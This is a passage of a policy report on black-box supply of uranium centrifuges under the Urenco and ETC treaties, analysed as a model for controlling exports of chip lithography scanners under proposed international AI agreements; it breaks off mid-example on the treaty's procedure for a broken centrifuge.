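# Black-box supply of uranium centrifuges as a model for exporting chip lithography scanners

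## Centrifuges, scanners and the meaning of black-box supply

Black-box supply means delivering working machines without sharing the knowledge needed to design or manufacture them. The term is used mainly in the trade in gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Urenco, an enrichment company with British, Dutch and German roots, runs a plant in New Mexico on this basis, and Russia has supplied centrifuges to China. Several proposals for international limits on AI would restrict who may receive lithography scanners, which print the patterns of computer chips, and this raises the question of whether suppliers could deliver scanners on similar terms.

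### Gas centrifuges

Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. These two isotopes, or forms of the element, behave alike chemically but differ slightly in mass, and only uranium-235 can sustain a nuclear chain reaction on its own. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and weapon designers prefer more than 90 percent.

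A gas centrifuge does this with a hollow cylinder, the rotor, that spins in a vacuum at 50,000 revolutions per minute or more. Operators feed in uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous compound. The rotation presses the heavier molecules harder against the wall, so the gas near the axis becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, give the separation between axis and wall, before any internal flow, as

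α₀ = exp[(M₂ − M₁)v² / 2RT]

where M₂ and M₁ are the molecular weights of the heavy and light gas, v is the speed of the rotor wall, T is the temperature and R is the gas constant. A rotor 20 centimetres across at 50,000 revolutions per minute has a wall speed of about 520 metres per second, which at room temperature gives a factor of roughly 1.18. A circulating flow then carries the lighter gas to one end of the cylinder and the heavier gas to the other. With that flow, centrifuges typically reach factors of 1.2 to 1.5.

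Speed matters most in the formula, and the strength and density of the rotor material limit it. Long rotors must also pass through speeds at which they bend and vibrate. Much of what a centrifuge supplier has to protect is how it solves these two problems.

A single centrifuge processes too little gas and enriches it too slightly, so plants connect hundreds or thousands of them in a cascade. They connect centrifuges in series to raise the enrichment level and in parallel to increase the flow.

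The separative work unit (SWU) measures how much sorting a plant does. It is not a unit of energy. For P kilograms of product, W of waste and F of feed, with uranium-235 concentrations x_P, x_W and x_F, the separative work is

ΔU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), with V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x/(1 − x)]

The physicist John Holdren works through an example in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*. To make one kilogram of uranium enriched to 5 percent uranium-235, with 0.3 percent left in the waste, a plant needs 11.75 kilograms of natural uranium and 7.29 SWU. A large reactor uses about 20,000 kilograms of this fuel a year, which requires 146,000 SWU. About 2,900 modern centrifuges, each producing 50 SWU a year, can supply it.

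The same arithmetic explains why enrichment plants worry governments. Producing a kilogram of 93 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium takes 202 SWU, but 71 percent of that work goes into reaching 5 percent, the level of reactor fuel. Most of the sorting happens early, when there is more material to sort. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, a tonne of natural uranium yields 120 to 130 kilograms of reactor fuel, which could be enriched further to yield 5.6 kilograms of weapons-grade material. On Holdren's figures, a simple bomb needs about 10,000 SWU, so the centrifuges that fuel one reactor could make material for about fifteen such bombs a year. Operators would not need to alter the centrifuges. They can feed the enriched product back through the same cascade, or rearrange the pipes to make a longer and narrower one.

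### Lithography scanners

A scanner projects the image of a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a silicon wafer, and chipmakers build up a circuit by repeating the step layer after layer. The smallest feature it can print follows the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how much light the optics collect and focus, and k₁ is a factor that depends on the process. Chipmakers can therefore print finer patterns with shorter wavelengths, better optics or a smaller k₁.

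Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use laser light of 248 or 193 nanometres and focus it with lenses. The most capable are immersion scanners, which hold a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* explains that the water made it possible to raise the numerical aperture (NA) above 1, and that NA now reaches 1.35. The ratio of wavelength to NA is then about 143 nanometres, and in practice these scanners can print features as small as 38 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light of 13.5 nanometres. Their NA is only 0.33 or 0.55, but the shorter wavelength lowers the ratio to 41 or 25 nanometres.

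That gain requires a far more unusual machine. According to ASML's *Light and lasers*, a laser flattens a falling droplet of molten tin, then a stronger pulse vaporises it into a plasma that emits the light, 50,000 times a second. Most materials absorb EUV light, so the optics are mirrors in a vacuum chamber, each with more than 100 layers and polished to less than an atom's thickness. The German firm Zeiss supplies the optics, so anyone copying the machine would have to reproduce Zeiss's work as well as ASML's.

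DUV machines can print patterns finer than a single exposure allows. *Extreme UV Keeps Pace with Moore's Law* (Fomenkov, Hsu and van Es) explains that chipmakers using 193-nanometre light split a pattern across several masks and pass the wafer through the machine repeatedly. EUV removes some of those steps. A treaty that listed only EUV scanners would therefore leave open a slower route to advanced chips.

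The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners. It also makes DUV scanners, as do the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. Of those two, only Nikon sells immersion machines.

This concentration attracts people who design AI treaties. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that besides ASML's monopoly, one company, Taiwan's TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. They conclude that monitoring production is feasible and that building secret factories for frontier AI chips is not feasible for now. Smaller and simpler factories would begin to matter if dangerous AI came to need less computing power, and Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking the manufacturing equipment as well as the chips.

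*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, has stricter rules for chip-making equipment than for chips. Members could sell each other AI chips with a presumption of approval. Transfers of chip-making equipment would need the consensus of the treaty's executive council, which would weigh the risk that the receiving state might divert the machines or withdraw from the treaty. The rules differ because AI chips are useful for a few years, while a factory can produce new ones for many. A particular concern is that a state could join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

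*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also lists restrictions on EUV machines, along with surveillance for new chip factories and inspections inside existing ones. Export controls alone may not be enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that shared controls on AI chips and their major components are hard to make robust against a country that later decides to break the agreement. Such a country would still have any machines already on its territory.

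### Where a black box draws the line

In 2011 the Dutch government asked its parliament to approve a treaty on enrichment plants in the United States that would use centrifuges from the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC). ETC, a joint venture of Urenco and the French firm Areva, holds the centrifuge design. In its explanatory note, the *Toelichtende Nota*, the government defined "black box" delivery as sending the centrifuges to the United States without the technological know-how. ETC would build the machines at Almelo in the Netherlands, its technicians would supervise their installation, and the operator would get only a licence to use the technology. The note concerned a plant that Areva planned in Idaho and later cancelled. The government added that the same arrangement applied to Urenco's plant in New Mexico and Areva's new plant in France.

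"Know-how" covers several kinds of knowledge, and black-box supply affects each differently. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), the export rules shared by a group of supplier governments, define "use", "production" and "development". Splitting "use" in two gives four layers of know-how.

| Layer | What it covers | Export-control term | Who holds it under black-box supply |
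|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | Running the machine day to day | Use | Recipient |
| Maintaining | Checking, repair, overhaul | Use | Depends on the machine and the contract |
| Manufacturing | Production engineering, assembly, testing, quality assurance | Production | Supplier |
| Designing | Design data, prototypes, turning design data into a product | Development | Supplier |

The bottom two rows are the enabling technology, the knowledge that would let a recipient build the machine itself. The Nuclear Suppliers Group asks suppliers of established enrichment technology to avoid transferring it "as far as practicable", and to deliver equipment under conditions that do not permit copying. Suppliers should still share the information that regulators require and that is needed for safe installation and operation. For the Idaho plant, for example, the Dutch government expected classified data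 to go to the United States for the American licensing procedure, so some sensitive knowledge would have been exported with the machines.

Maintenance complicates black-box supply because someone who repairs a machine has to open it, and may learn a good deal about its parts, its tolerances and the ways it fails. *Stemming the Spread of Enrichment Technology* (Habib, Jain and colleagues, 2006) argues that black-box centrifuge plants are feasible because the machines need little or no maintenance, so the supplier can seal them off from the host state's technical staff. That is true of only some designs. The World Nuclear Association, for example, describes the 13-metre American Centrifuge as needing regular maintenance. Scanners look even less promising. An EUV machine constantly vaporises tin inside itself and holds its optics in place with thousands of moving actuators, so a supplier probably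 could not seal it and leave it to run without maintenance.

The two main centrifuge cases differ in what the recipient could do for itself. Urenco's plant at Eunice, New Mexico, has been producing since June 2010, and the company reports in *UUSA achieves 50 Million SWU Milestone* (2024) that it meets nearly a third of American needs for enriched uranium. ETC supplies the centrifuges, and the United States hosts them without having their design.

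Russia's black-box plant in China dates from 1995, according to Habib and colleagues. Russian-supplied centrifuges now provide 1.5 million SWU a year of China's estimated capacity of about 9 million, and the World Nuclear Association attributes the rest to indigenous technology. China therefore learned to build its own centrifuges, though it is unclear from the capacity figures whether the Russian machines helped. Both host states already had nuclear weapons when the machines arrived, so diversion of a delivered plant was less alarming there than it would be elsewhere.

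### Copying and misuse

A supplier may fear that the recipient will copy the machines or use them for a forbidden purpose. Withholding the design makes copying harder, but does not by itself prevent misuse, because a recipient that can run a centrifuge plant to make reactor fuel can try to run it to make bomb material.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has separate provisions for copying and misuse. It asks suppliers to withhold enabling technology so that the plant is harder to copy. To guard against misuse, it asks them to seek a legally binding undertaking that the recipient will not modify or operate the plant to enrich uranium above 20 percent. Suppliers are also asked to design the plant to prevent such enrichment as far as practicable. International inspections also guard against misuse.

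Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for Urenco in the Netherlands, copied centrifuge blueprints and used them to build an enrichment plant in Pakistan. As Wood and colleagues recount, he later sold parts and drawings to Iran and Libya. The designs leaked from the supplier's side, so sealing the machines at customers' sites would not have prevented the leak. Copied centrifuges are also easy to hide. A plant uses about as much power per square metre as a restaurant, and a building of 500 square metres could hold enough machines to turn reactor fuel into bomb material.

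A host state could misuse a delivered plant very quickly. Habib and colleagues report an expert's estimate that, with preparation, the state could re-pipe a seized plant in as little as two weeks. In their worst case, the state recycles the gas through the existing cascade and might have weapon-usable material in only a few hours. The expert, Alexander Glaser, wrote two years later with Wood and Kemp of beginning the conversion in "a matter of days". The two-week estimate seems safer to plan with, but even that leaves governments little time to respond. However, the state would have to take over a known plant and shut out the inspectors, which Habib and colleagues note would make its intentions obvious. A black box therefore helps indirectly, because a state that cannot build a second, secret plant has to break its promises openly.

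For scanners, copying would mean that the recipient learned to build its own lithography machines, which no supplier could then withhold or track. Misuse would mean using a delivered scanner to print AI chips that a treaty didn't allow. The processes that make AI chips also make smartphone processors, much as one centrifuge plant can supply reactors or bombs. The finished chips are easier to tell apart. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes in its commentary that today's AI chips have large high-bandwidth memory and specialised matrix-multiplication circuits. However well the supplier guards the scanner's design, someone has to examine what the factory makes to find forbidden production.

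## How the Urenco plant in New Mexico runs without the design of its centrifuges

ETC keeps the design of the centrifuges used at Eunice, and a committee of four European governments decides whether anyone outside their territory may receive it. The governments have reason to be strict, because Urenco's designs have leaked twice.

### How the designs leaked

Khan worked for FDO, a Dutch laboratory that did contract work for UCN, Urenco's Dutch partner. As Jack Boureston recounts in Nuclear Engineering International, Khan gained access in 1974 to classified design documents for centrifuges that could each produce 2 to 5 SWU a year. He left for Pakistan in 1975 with information on several models. A veteran of the programme blamed the lapse on haste, saying that UCN wanted to set up a German centrifuge, the G-2, in the Netherlands soon after the partners had agreed to pool their work, and that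 Khan got to see much of its design data.

So the theft happened while one partner was passing a design to another. Every such transfer produces more copies of the drawings and requires more people to read them. Delivering finished machines avoids much of that.

Western intelligence agencies later estimated that Pakistan could produce between 9,000 and 15,000 SWU a year with copied German machines, enough for roughly one bomb a year on Holdren's figure of 10,000 SWU for a simple bomb. Khan's customers found copying harder. Iran obtained blueprints in about 1987 and bought some 2,000 components, but until 1997 it was still mainly trying to get a centrifuge to work. Libya told the IAEA that it had failed to produce a working centrifuge, even with help from a European expert. Drawings alone were not enough, so a supplier has good reason to guard its manufacturing knowledge as carefully as the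 design.

The second leak went to Iraq, again through a contractor. At least two experts from MAN Technologie, a German firm that worked with Urenco, gave Iraq blueprints of an early German centrifuge and a nearly complete set for the TC-11, then an advanced carbon-fibre machine. The Dutch government had tightened security after Khan, but Boureston notes that the lessons had not spread to Germany. An investigation in the 1990s found no evidence that Urenco's own staff had taken part. Urenco still tightened its internal controls and severely limited what consultants and contractors could see.

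### Who holds the design and who decides

The Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970, and Urenco was founded in 1971. According to Mark Hibbs and Christhian Rengifo's 2013 Carnegie Endowment article, *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, a Joint Committee of the three governments supervises the company under the treaty and makes all its decisions by consensus.

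For three decades Urenco both owned the centrifuge technology and used it. Then Areva wanted centrifuges to replace an old plant whose process used a lot of electricity. Urenco transferred its know-how to a new company, ETC, and Areva bought half of that company. Both owners received licences to use the technology in their plants. According to Bannink, Diehl and Mariotte in *URENCO's Role In The Nuclear Fuel Chain*, ETC was founded in October 2003 and is the only company that develops, makes, supplies and installs the centrifuges. Areva's share now belongs to Orano.

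The Treaty of Cardiff, which added France to the arrangement, took effect in July 2006. The treaty, published by the UK government as *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2007), sets up a Quadripartite Committee with one representative from each of the four governments. The committee decides unanimously on any transfer of ETC's technology outside their territories and any licence to use it there. It also approves the sites of ETC's factories and any change in who controls the company, and ETC must carry out its directives.

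Unanimity makes the rules hard to loosen or tighten, since one government can block either a stricter directive or a sale that the other three want.

Under the treaty, the governments must ensure that owning shares in ETC gives nobody access to classified information. So although Urenco owns half of ETC, which holds the centrifuge design, it has no right to read the design. Hibbs and Rengifo add that the shareholders must not give ETC's management any commercial data, a restriction meant to satisfy European competition authorities.

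In return, the operators have a secure supply. Nothing in the Cardiff treaty may hinder the right of Urenco and Areva to receive as many centrifuges as they certify they need, and ETC may not discriminate between customers or plants within the four countries. A company that could not count on replacements would have a stronger motive to learn to make its own.

Hibbs and Rengifo write that all plants using ETC technology, in Europe as well as the United States, are in principle black boxes to the firms that operate them. The United States may find these terms easier to accept because Urenco works under similar limits in Europe.

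In 2013 all of Urenco's owners were considering a sale, and the Dutch government wanted the treaty governments to keep the power to veto share sales and dismiss directors. Other shareholders warned that these powers would deter buyers. Hibbs and Rengifo judged that a sale would probably not increase the risk of proliferation, because under this structure the governments, not the shareholders, control access to the technology. That judgement has not been tested, because the British and Dutch governments and the German utilities still own Urenco in 2026.

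The treaties do less to restrain the supplier governments. In June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had asked it to help re-establish a supply of fuel for military reactors. British naval reactors use weapons-grade uranium. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) examines whether the partners could refuse. The Almelo treaty forbids Urenco's enterprises to make weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons, but that does not cover submarine fuel. It also forbids the partners to exploit the process commercially outside the consortium, but that would not cover a military plant, which is not commercial.

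Neither committee has explicit power to deny centrifuges to a member state. The partners could still stop the supply through their votes in ETC, but the Panel expects the project to go ahead. Consensus among suppliers therefore gives them firm control over outsiders but much less over one another.

### From the factory to the cascade hall

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, needs some design information before any centrifuge reaches the United States, because it has to satisfy itself that the plant will be safe. Hibbs and Rengifo call the resulting disclosures "gray" areas. ETC has given limited classified information, divided into compartments, to regulators and to people who build centrifuges for the plants. In the United States, a few people at the NRC and at Urenco's American subsidiary have received some of the design information. Formal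 agreements govern how they classify and share it, and both government committees oversee security at Urenco's plants.

The supplier governments have some control over the transfer of classified data to the United States. For Areva's planned plant in Idaho, according to the *Toelichtende Nota*, ETC's classified data could go there only after a unanimous vote of the Quadripartite Committee, which could vote only once a treaty with the United States was in force. The governments would therefore have had binding commitments before any of the data left Europe.

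**Manufacture.** The Cardiff treaty requires anyone who sees information graded confidential or higher at ETC's factory in Almelo to have a security clearance from a national agency and a need to know. Nationals of countries outside the four also need the committee's agreement. Visitors to restricted areas need advance written accreditation, which sets the length of the visit and the highest grade of information they may see. Such rules are aimed at the route Khan used, since a contractor's employee with a general reason to be in the building would not qualify for access.

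A centrifuge is itself classified, because the treaty's definition of classified information includes information "incorporated in centrifuge plant equipment and components". A loose rotor part should therefore be protected as carefully as a drawing of it. Once the equipment reaches New Mexico, the 1992 Treaty of Washington governs its protection.

**Assembly and installation.** The plans for the Eunice plant, officially the National Enrichment Facility, called for assembling centrifuges on site, although the phrase "black box" suggests a sealed machine that arrives ready to run. The facility's *Safety Analysis Report* (2004) includes a Centrifuge Assembly Building, and a list of ventilation drawings filed with the NRC has separate entries for storing components, assembling centrifuges and storing centrifuges. Builders were to make the floors of the cascade halls especially flat so that crews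 could move assembled centrifuges across them. The crews would then mount the machines on precast concrete supports.

This fits the Dutch government's account of manufacture at Almelo, provided that the factory ships at least some of the centrifuges in parts. It also explains why Hibbs and Rengifo list people who build centrifuges among those with classified knowledge. Someone who assembles a centrifuge handles the rotor and bearings and learns how they fit together, which is more than an operator needs to know. Assembly is probably where the design is most exposed. It is unclear how much assembly still takes place at Eunice for the newest cascades. A supplier that wanted a stricter black box could finish and seal each machine at home, if the machine could survive shipping.

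**Operation.** Plant staff mostly work on what goes into and comes out of the centrifuges. LES's *Safety Analysis Report*, which the Urenco subsidiary that holds the licence revised in 2023, describes the process:

- Operators heat cylinders holding up to 12.7 tonnes of solid uranium hexafluoride until it turns into gas, and remove impurities such as air.
- The gas enters each centrifuge through a central post, around which the rotor spins inside an outer casing. The enriched and depleted streams leave through the same post.
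- Pumps draw the two streams into separate chilled cylinders, where the gas freezes. Staff then melt the enriched material in a pressure vessel to take a sample and check its enrichment.

To run the plant, the staff need to know about pressures, flows, temperatures and enrichment levels, but not how ETC balances a rotor or what fibres it uses. The plant has workshops where staff dismantle and rebuild pumps and valves, so the operator can maintain most of the equipment around the centrifuges itself. The centrifuges rarely need maintenance, so their casings can stay closed.

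ETC, which designs the centrifuges, also receives information from the plants that use them. Under the Cardiff treaty, the governments help ETC obtain any centrifuge technology that these plants generate. The Dutch government thought ETC needed access to operating data to keep an American plant efficient and safe. ETC therefore learns from every plant, while an operator learns mainly from its own.

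The Eunice plant's ordinary limit was 5.5 percent uranium-235. In September 2025 the NRC allowed it to enrich to 10 percent, and it has now filled its first cylinder of the more enriched fuel (World Nuclear News, *Urenco USA marks first commercial LEU+ production*, 2026). The permission covers all of the plant's cascades. The changes in LES's 2023 application are mostly meant to prevent an accidental chain reaction, for example by spacing containers further apart and labelling them.

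The higher limit brings the product closer to weapons material. By the separative-work formula, with the assumptions in Holdren's example, enriching uranium to 10 percent takes about 83 percent of the work needed to reach 93 percent, while enriching it to 5 percent takes 71 percent. This is a modest concern in a nuclear-armed state where regulators and customers are watching.

When a centrifuge breaks, someone may have to open its casing. LES's report lists "Centrifuge Test and Post Mortem Facilities" at Eunice, with their own system for filtering exhaust air. A post-mortem examination would reveal the inside of the machine and its weak points, which would help ETC but also anyone trying to copy the design. It is unclear whether ETC's technicians do this work alone. If staff of the American subsidiary take part, they are among the few people with classified knowledge.

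It is also unclear what happens to a centrifuge after the examination. The plant sends its radioactive waste to licensed disposal sites, but a discarded rotor can reveal the design as well as carry contamination. Burying it would deal with the contamination, but to protect the design, someone would have to destroy the revealing parts or guard them indefinitely. Urenco plans to start refurbishing its older cascades in 2027. If that includes replacing centrifuges, the number of used machines could grow quickly.

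Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the site handles these last steps, because the public version of the National Enrichment Facility licence application understandably omits the plan for protecting classified matter. A government that wanted to copy the arrangement would have to ask the participants for the details, especially about assembly, post-mortems and scrap, since at each of these stages someone may legitimately handle the inside of a centrifuge on the recipient's territory.

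### Capacity and supply in 2026

The Eunice plant is the only commercial enrichment plant in the United States. It had reached 2.7 million SWU a year by mid-2013, three years after it opened, according to Bannink and colleagues. World Nuclear News' later article *Urenco to build new US enrichment plant capacity* gives about 4.3 million SWU from some 64 cascades.

Urenco is now adding eight cascades with a combined capacity of 700,000 SWU a year. The first started in May 2025 and the sixth by October 2026, and Urenco expects to finish in spring 2027. Six of the eight would bring the plant's capacity to about 4.8 million SWU a year, enough for roughly 33 of the large reactors in Holdren's example.

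Estimates of the plant's capacity before the expansion differ. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026) gives 4.9 million SWU for 2023, before the new cascades, which would put the present total above 5.4 million. The panel's *Urenco USA is halfway through its planned expansion* (2026), published a month later, gives 4.65 million after the first four new cascades. The second estimate agrees with the 4.3 million figure and is the better one to use.

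Urenco plans to expand further by building a new plant on the same site, according to World Nuclear News' *Milestone for Urenco USA expansion project* (2026). It plans to begin construction in 2029, start the first cascades in 2032 and continue installing them until 2036. The new plant would add 2.1 million SWU, bringing the total to about 7.1 million.

ETC very probably supplies the new cascades on the old terms, though the evidence is about its owners and the treaties, not the supply contract. The International Panel on Fissile Materials wrote in July 2026 that ETC currently supplies the centrifuges for Urenco's plants and that Urenco and Orano own it equally. The *GRI Index 2025* also gives Urenco's share as half. The treaties are still in place, and Urenco's *Annual report and accounts 2024* names Almelo, Washington and Cardiff as the basis of its commitment to non-proliferation. When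 the four governments negotiated a newer treaty with the United States in 2011, Urenco asked them to leave Eunice under the 1992 one, arguing that a change would create legal uncertainty and large costs.

The expansion also shows how much an operator under black-box supply depends on its supplier staying in business. In October 2012, as orders for new centrifuges dwindled, ETC announced that it would cut up to 1,400 of its 2,000 jobs. Urenco could not have bought the same machine from another maker. The cuts also created a security risk, because some of the departing employees presumably took knowledge of classified details with them.

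Urenco's plans for Eunice also extend to 2036, when the Cardiff treaty's first 30-year term ends. The treaty then renews automatically for ten years at a time unless a government gives a year's notice of withdrawal. If one does, the rules on peaceful use, safeguards and classified information stay in force until the governments agree on replacements.

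## What the 1992 Treaty of Washington obliges each side to do

The supplier governments will let centrifuge technology leave their territory only under a treaty with the receiving country. The British, Dutch and German governments signed one with the United States in Washington on 24 July 1992 for the plant now at Eunice, which opened almost eighteen years later. The treaty replaced a narrower agreement of April 1990. That agreement let Urenco send the classified and proprietary information it needed to obtain American licences (Tractatenblad 1990, the official Dutch treaty series), well before any machine crossed the Atlantic.

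Urenco and its American partners originally planned to build the plant in Louisiana, according to Power Magazine. The treaty defines the plant only as the one their joint venture would build in the United States, so it could still apply when the project moved to New Mexico.

### What the treaty allows the supplier to send

Article II of the English text (Tractatenblad, 1992) requires the three European governments to permit the transfer of "centrifuge technology" to the joint venture so that it can establish, construct and operate the plant. Article I defines that technology as including "information and know-how". The treaty thus permits Urenco to send the kind of knowledge that black-box supply withholds. It does not mention a black box, and no article requires the supplier to withhold the design or the manufacturing methods.

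The treaty therefore allows black-box supply but does not require it. The practice depends mainly on ETC's licence and on the European governments' control over what ETC may release. Article II lets these governments refuse some transfers, because they must permit them only as far as their own laws and other treaties allow. The stated purpose of the transfers also supports this practice, since operating a plant does not require the ability to make centrifuges.

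This makes the restriction easier to relax than a treaty obligation. If the European governments and ETC decided to let an American factory make parts for Eunice, they might not have to amend the Treaty of Washington. A supplier state that wanted a black-box restriction to outlast a change of government or commercial policy would have to write it into its treaty with the buyer.

### Limits on use

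Article III allows only "peaceful, non-explosive purposes" for the transferred technology and equipment, the plant, the nuclear material inside it and the enriched uranium it produces. The same restriction applies to what the treaty calls special nuclear material (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium) if it is made by using that uranium. It therefore covers the plutonium that forms from uranium-238 when a utility burns fuel from Eunice. There is a dispute over whether the restriction also bars using Eunice uranium to make tritium for American warheads. Garvey (2012) examined this question for a member of Congress in *Peaceful Use Restrictions on Uranium Enriched at the Urenco Uranium Enrichment Facility*.

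Depleted uranium, the waste from enrichment, has less protection. The treaty classes it as source material, which Article III covers only while it is in the plant, so on the plain wording the undertaking no longer applies once the operator ships it elsewhere. In Holdren's example, more than nine-tenths of the uranium fed into the plant comes out as depleted uranium.

Article III sets no limit on the level of enrichment. The NRC licence sets the ceiling at Eunice, so the treaty did not have to change when the NRC raised that ceiling in 2025. A supplier that wants to limit the level, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines recommend, would need to add a numerical limit to the treaty.

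Submarine fuel is not an explosive use, but it would be hard to call it a peaceful one, so the word "peaceful" adds a restriction of its own. The supplier states are less restricted at home. In June 2026 the Dutch foreign minister told parliament that Britain, when Urenco was founded, had reserved the right to use the company's technology for national defence (Berendsen (2026), in *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*). The International Panel on Fissile Materials notes that it is unclear whether anyone documented this reservation at the time. The text that governs Eunice contains no such reservation for the United States.

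Some of the data generated at Eunice is secret under American law, and Article III requires the Europeans, too, to use it only for peaceful purposes. Britain would therefore have to keep such data out of any military enrichment plant, even if ETC supplied the centrifuges. An agreed minute to the treaty confirms that the restriction does not cover data generated outside the United States.

**Inspection.** Article IV requires international safeguards on the nuclear material while it is in the United States. As a nuclear-weapon state, the United States has no general duty to admit IAEA inspectors. The *Toelichtende Nota* explains that the United States has voluntarily accepted safeguards on its civil nuclear activities since 1980. It keeps a list of eligible facilities, and inspectors may visit any of them. The Treaty of Washington obliges the United States to put the Eunice plant on the list.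 Under the treaty, carrying out the existing agreement between the United States and the IAEA is enough to meet the safeguards requirement.

Being on the list does not guarantee regular inspections. The four governments agreed that the plant should have safeguards equivalent to those at commercial centrifuge plants in Europe, but they promised only to use their "best endeavors" to arrange them. The European standard came from the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, in which six countries, the IAEA and the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) worked out between 1980 and 1983 how to inspect centrifuge plants. The governments could try in good faith to bring that standard to Eunice and still fail, for example if the IAEA preferred to spend its inspection budget in countries without nuclear weapons.

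The United States may also move material out of safeguards, because its agreement with the IAEA allows it to transfer nuclear material from a listed facility to an unlisted one. The agreed minute, which the Tractatenblad prints only in Dutch, requires the United States to tell the Europeans in advance if such a transfer is likely to affect material from Eunice. The Europeans may then ask for consultations but cannot veto the transfer. The peaceful-use undertaking would still apply to the material, though the Europeans would have to rely on the American government's assurances about how it was used.

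**Exports of uranium.** Under Article VI, the United States may export the plant's uranium only after the receiving government has given assurances at least equivalent to those in the treaty. These assurances cover peaceful use, safeguards, physical protection and further transfers, so the conditions should pass from one recipient to the next. For exports to states without nuclear weapons, the United States must also apply the Nuclear Suppliers Group's principles.

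The agreed minute lists 18 countries that may receive the uranium, in addition to Euratom's members and Taiwan, and shipments to them do not need European consent each time. The United States can add a country by sending the three European governments a diplomatic note. This arrangement suits uranium fuel, which power companies trade routinely, but it leaves the choice of customers largely to the United States, the state receiving the centrifuges.

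### Limits on copying

The treaty is much stricter about technology than about uranium. Article VI allows the United States to send centrifuge technology only to the other parties, regardless of any assurances. The *Toelichtende Nota* interprets a similar clause in a later treaty as covering the centrifuges as well as the knowledge. The definition in the Treaty of Washington is broad enough to support the same reading.

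France never joined the Treaty of Washington, so the United States may not pass the technology on to France under this treaty, even though a French company now owns half of ETC. France can get centrifuges directly from ETC under the Treaty of Cardiff.

Article VIII governs how secrets enter the United States. Classified information travels by diplomatic bag or another agreed secure route and goes first to the NRC. The NRC gives it an American classification and must protect it at least as well as the European governments did. It may not lower or remove that classification without the consent of the Tripartite Agency, through which the three national security authorities act together, in rotation. The Europeans could therefore keep an old rotor drawing secret even if American officials decided it no longer needed protection.

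The Europeans have less control over who sees the drawing, because under Article IX either the NRC or a European security authority can authorise a person's access. The NRC can therefore clear an American engineer without asking them. The United States must also protect classified information that arises from using the transferred information, so notes on how a centrifuge performs need protection as well as the original documents.

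Article XI deals with copying most directly. The American government may use transferred information only for purposes the treaty provides for, unless the three European governments agree in writing. The Dutch government interpreted the equivalent clause in the later treaty to mean that the United States may not use ETC's data for its own enrichment activities. This limit matters because the American government has its own reasons to develop centrifuges, and the NRC legitimately receives some of the design information. Article XI also requires the government to respect trade secrets and to give notice if it expects to lose the ability to protect them.

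If classified information is lost or disclosed, or disclosure is reasonably suspected, Article X requires the NRC to tell the Europeans "without delay". American authorities alone decide whether to investigate and prosecute. They must use their best efforts to let the Europeans submit evidence, and must tell them whether a prosecution took place and how it ended.

The treaty obliges the United States to tell Europe about leaks, but it does not oblige Europe to tell the United States about leaks from European factories, where both of Urenco's known major leaks began. This was understandable in 1992, when Europe was sending its secrets to the United States, but an American operator also has an interest in knowing whether the design of its machines has spread.

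### What the treaty leaves out

The treaty gives the supplier states no right to inspect the plant. Even after a breach, they cannot order the operator to shut it down or return the machines. No article sets penalties or provides for arbitration. Under Article XIII, the governments consult "as necessary" about how to interpret and apply the treaty, with no further procedure if consultations fail.

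The closest the treaty comes to supplier oversight is a right to information. Article II gives the Europeans and Urenco access, "as appropriate" and subject to American law, to national security information about the plant's safeguards and security systems. This access does not entitle them to inspect those systems on site.

The agreed minute goes further in the recipient's favour, providing that American law controls the technology in the United States and that the treaty creates no additional duty to track it. The Europeans therefore have no treaty right to a regular inventory of centrifuges and documents. Urenco owns the plant and ETC's technicians install the machines, so the companies probably still know where the centrifuges are. A supplier would have less reason to be confident of this if an unrelated foreign company owned the machines.

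These omissions make sense between allies, especially when the recipient already has nuclear weapons and would gain little by seizing a commercial plant. Rival states would have much more reason to ask for inspection and remedies. They could borrow the Treaty of Washington's well-developed clauses on peaceful use and secrecy, but they would have to find enforcement provisions elsewhere.

### The Annex and a broken centrifuge

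American secrecy law creates a problem for a foreign supplier because a technical record from Eunice can become an American secret even though Europeans designed the machine. The legal definition of Restricted Data includes all data on "the production of special nuclear material" unless the government has declassified it or removed it from the category (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Enriched uranium is special nuclear material, so the definition covers data on producing it. Sending Restricted Data abroad requires a nuclear cooperation agreement and may require more.

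Urenco needs such records to support the plant, so the governments agreed that it could have access to the plant's Restricted Data if the data contained nothing new to it. Article II provides that this access does not count as communicating Restricted Data under the relevant section of American law, apparently because it reveals no secrets to Urenco.

Under the Annex's procedure for checking, Urenco writes a Technology Guide describing the classified data it expects the plant to generate, and the American government reviews and accepts it. The guide gives average values, the outer limits of each range and the types of malfunction that may occur. Urenco supports it with records from its other plants, including their rarest and most extreme incidents, and may add data from prototypes and computer models.

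Suppose that the guide gives a range of 5 to 20 years for a certain bearing to wear out, and that a centrifuge at Eunice fails after nine years for this reason. The numbers are invented, but the procedure is the treaty's:

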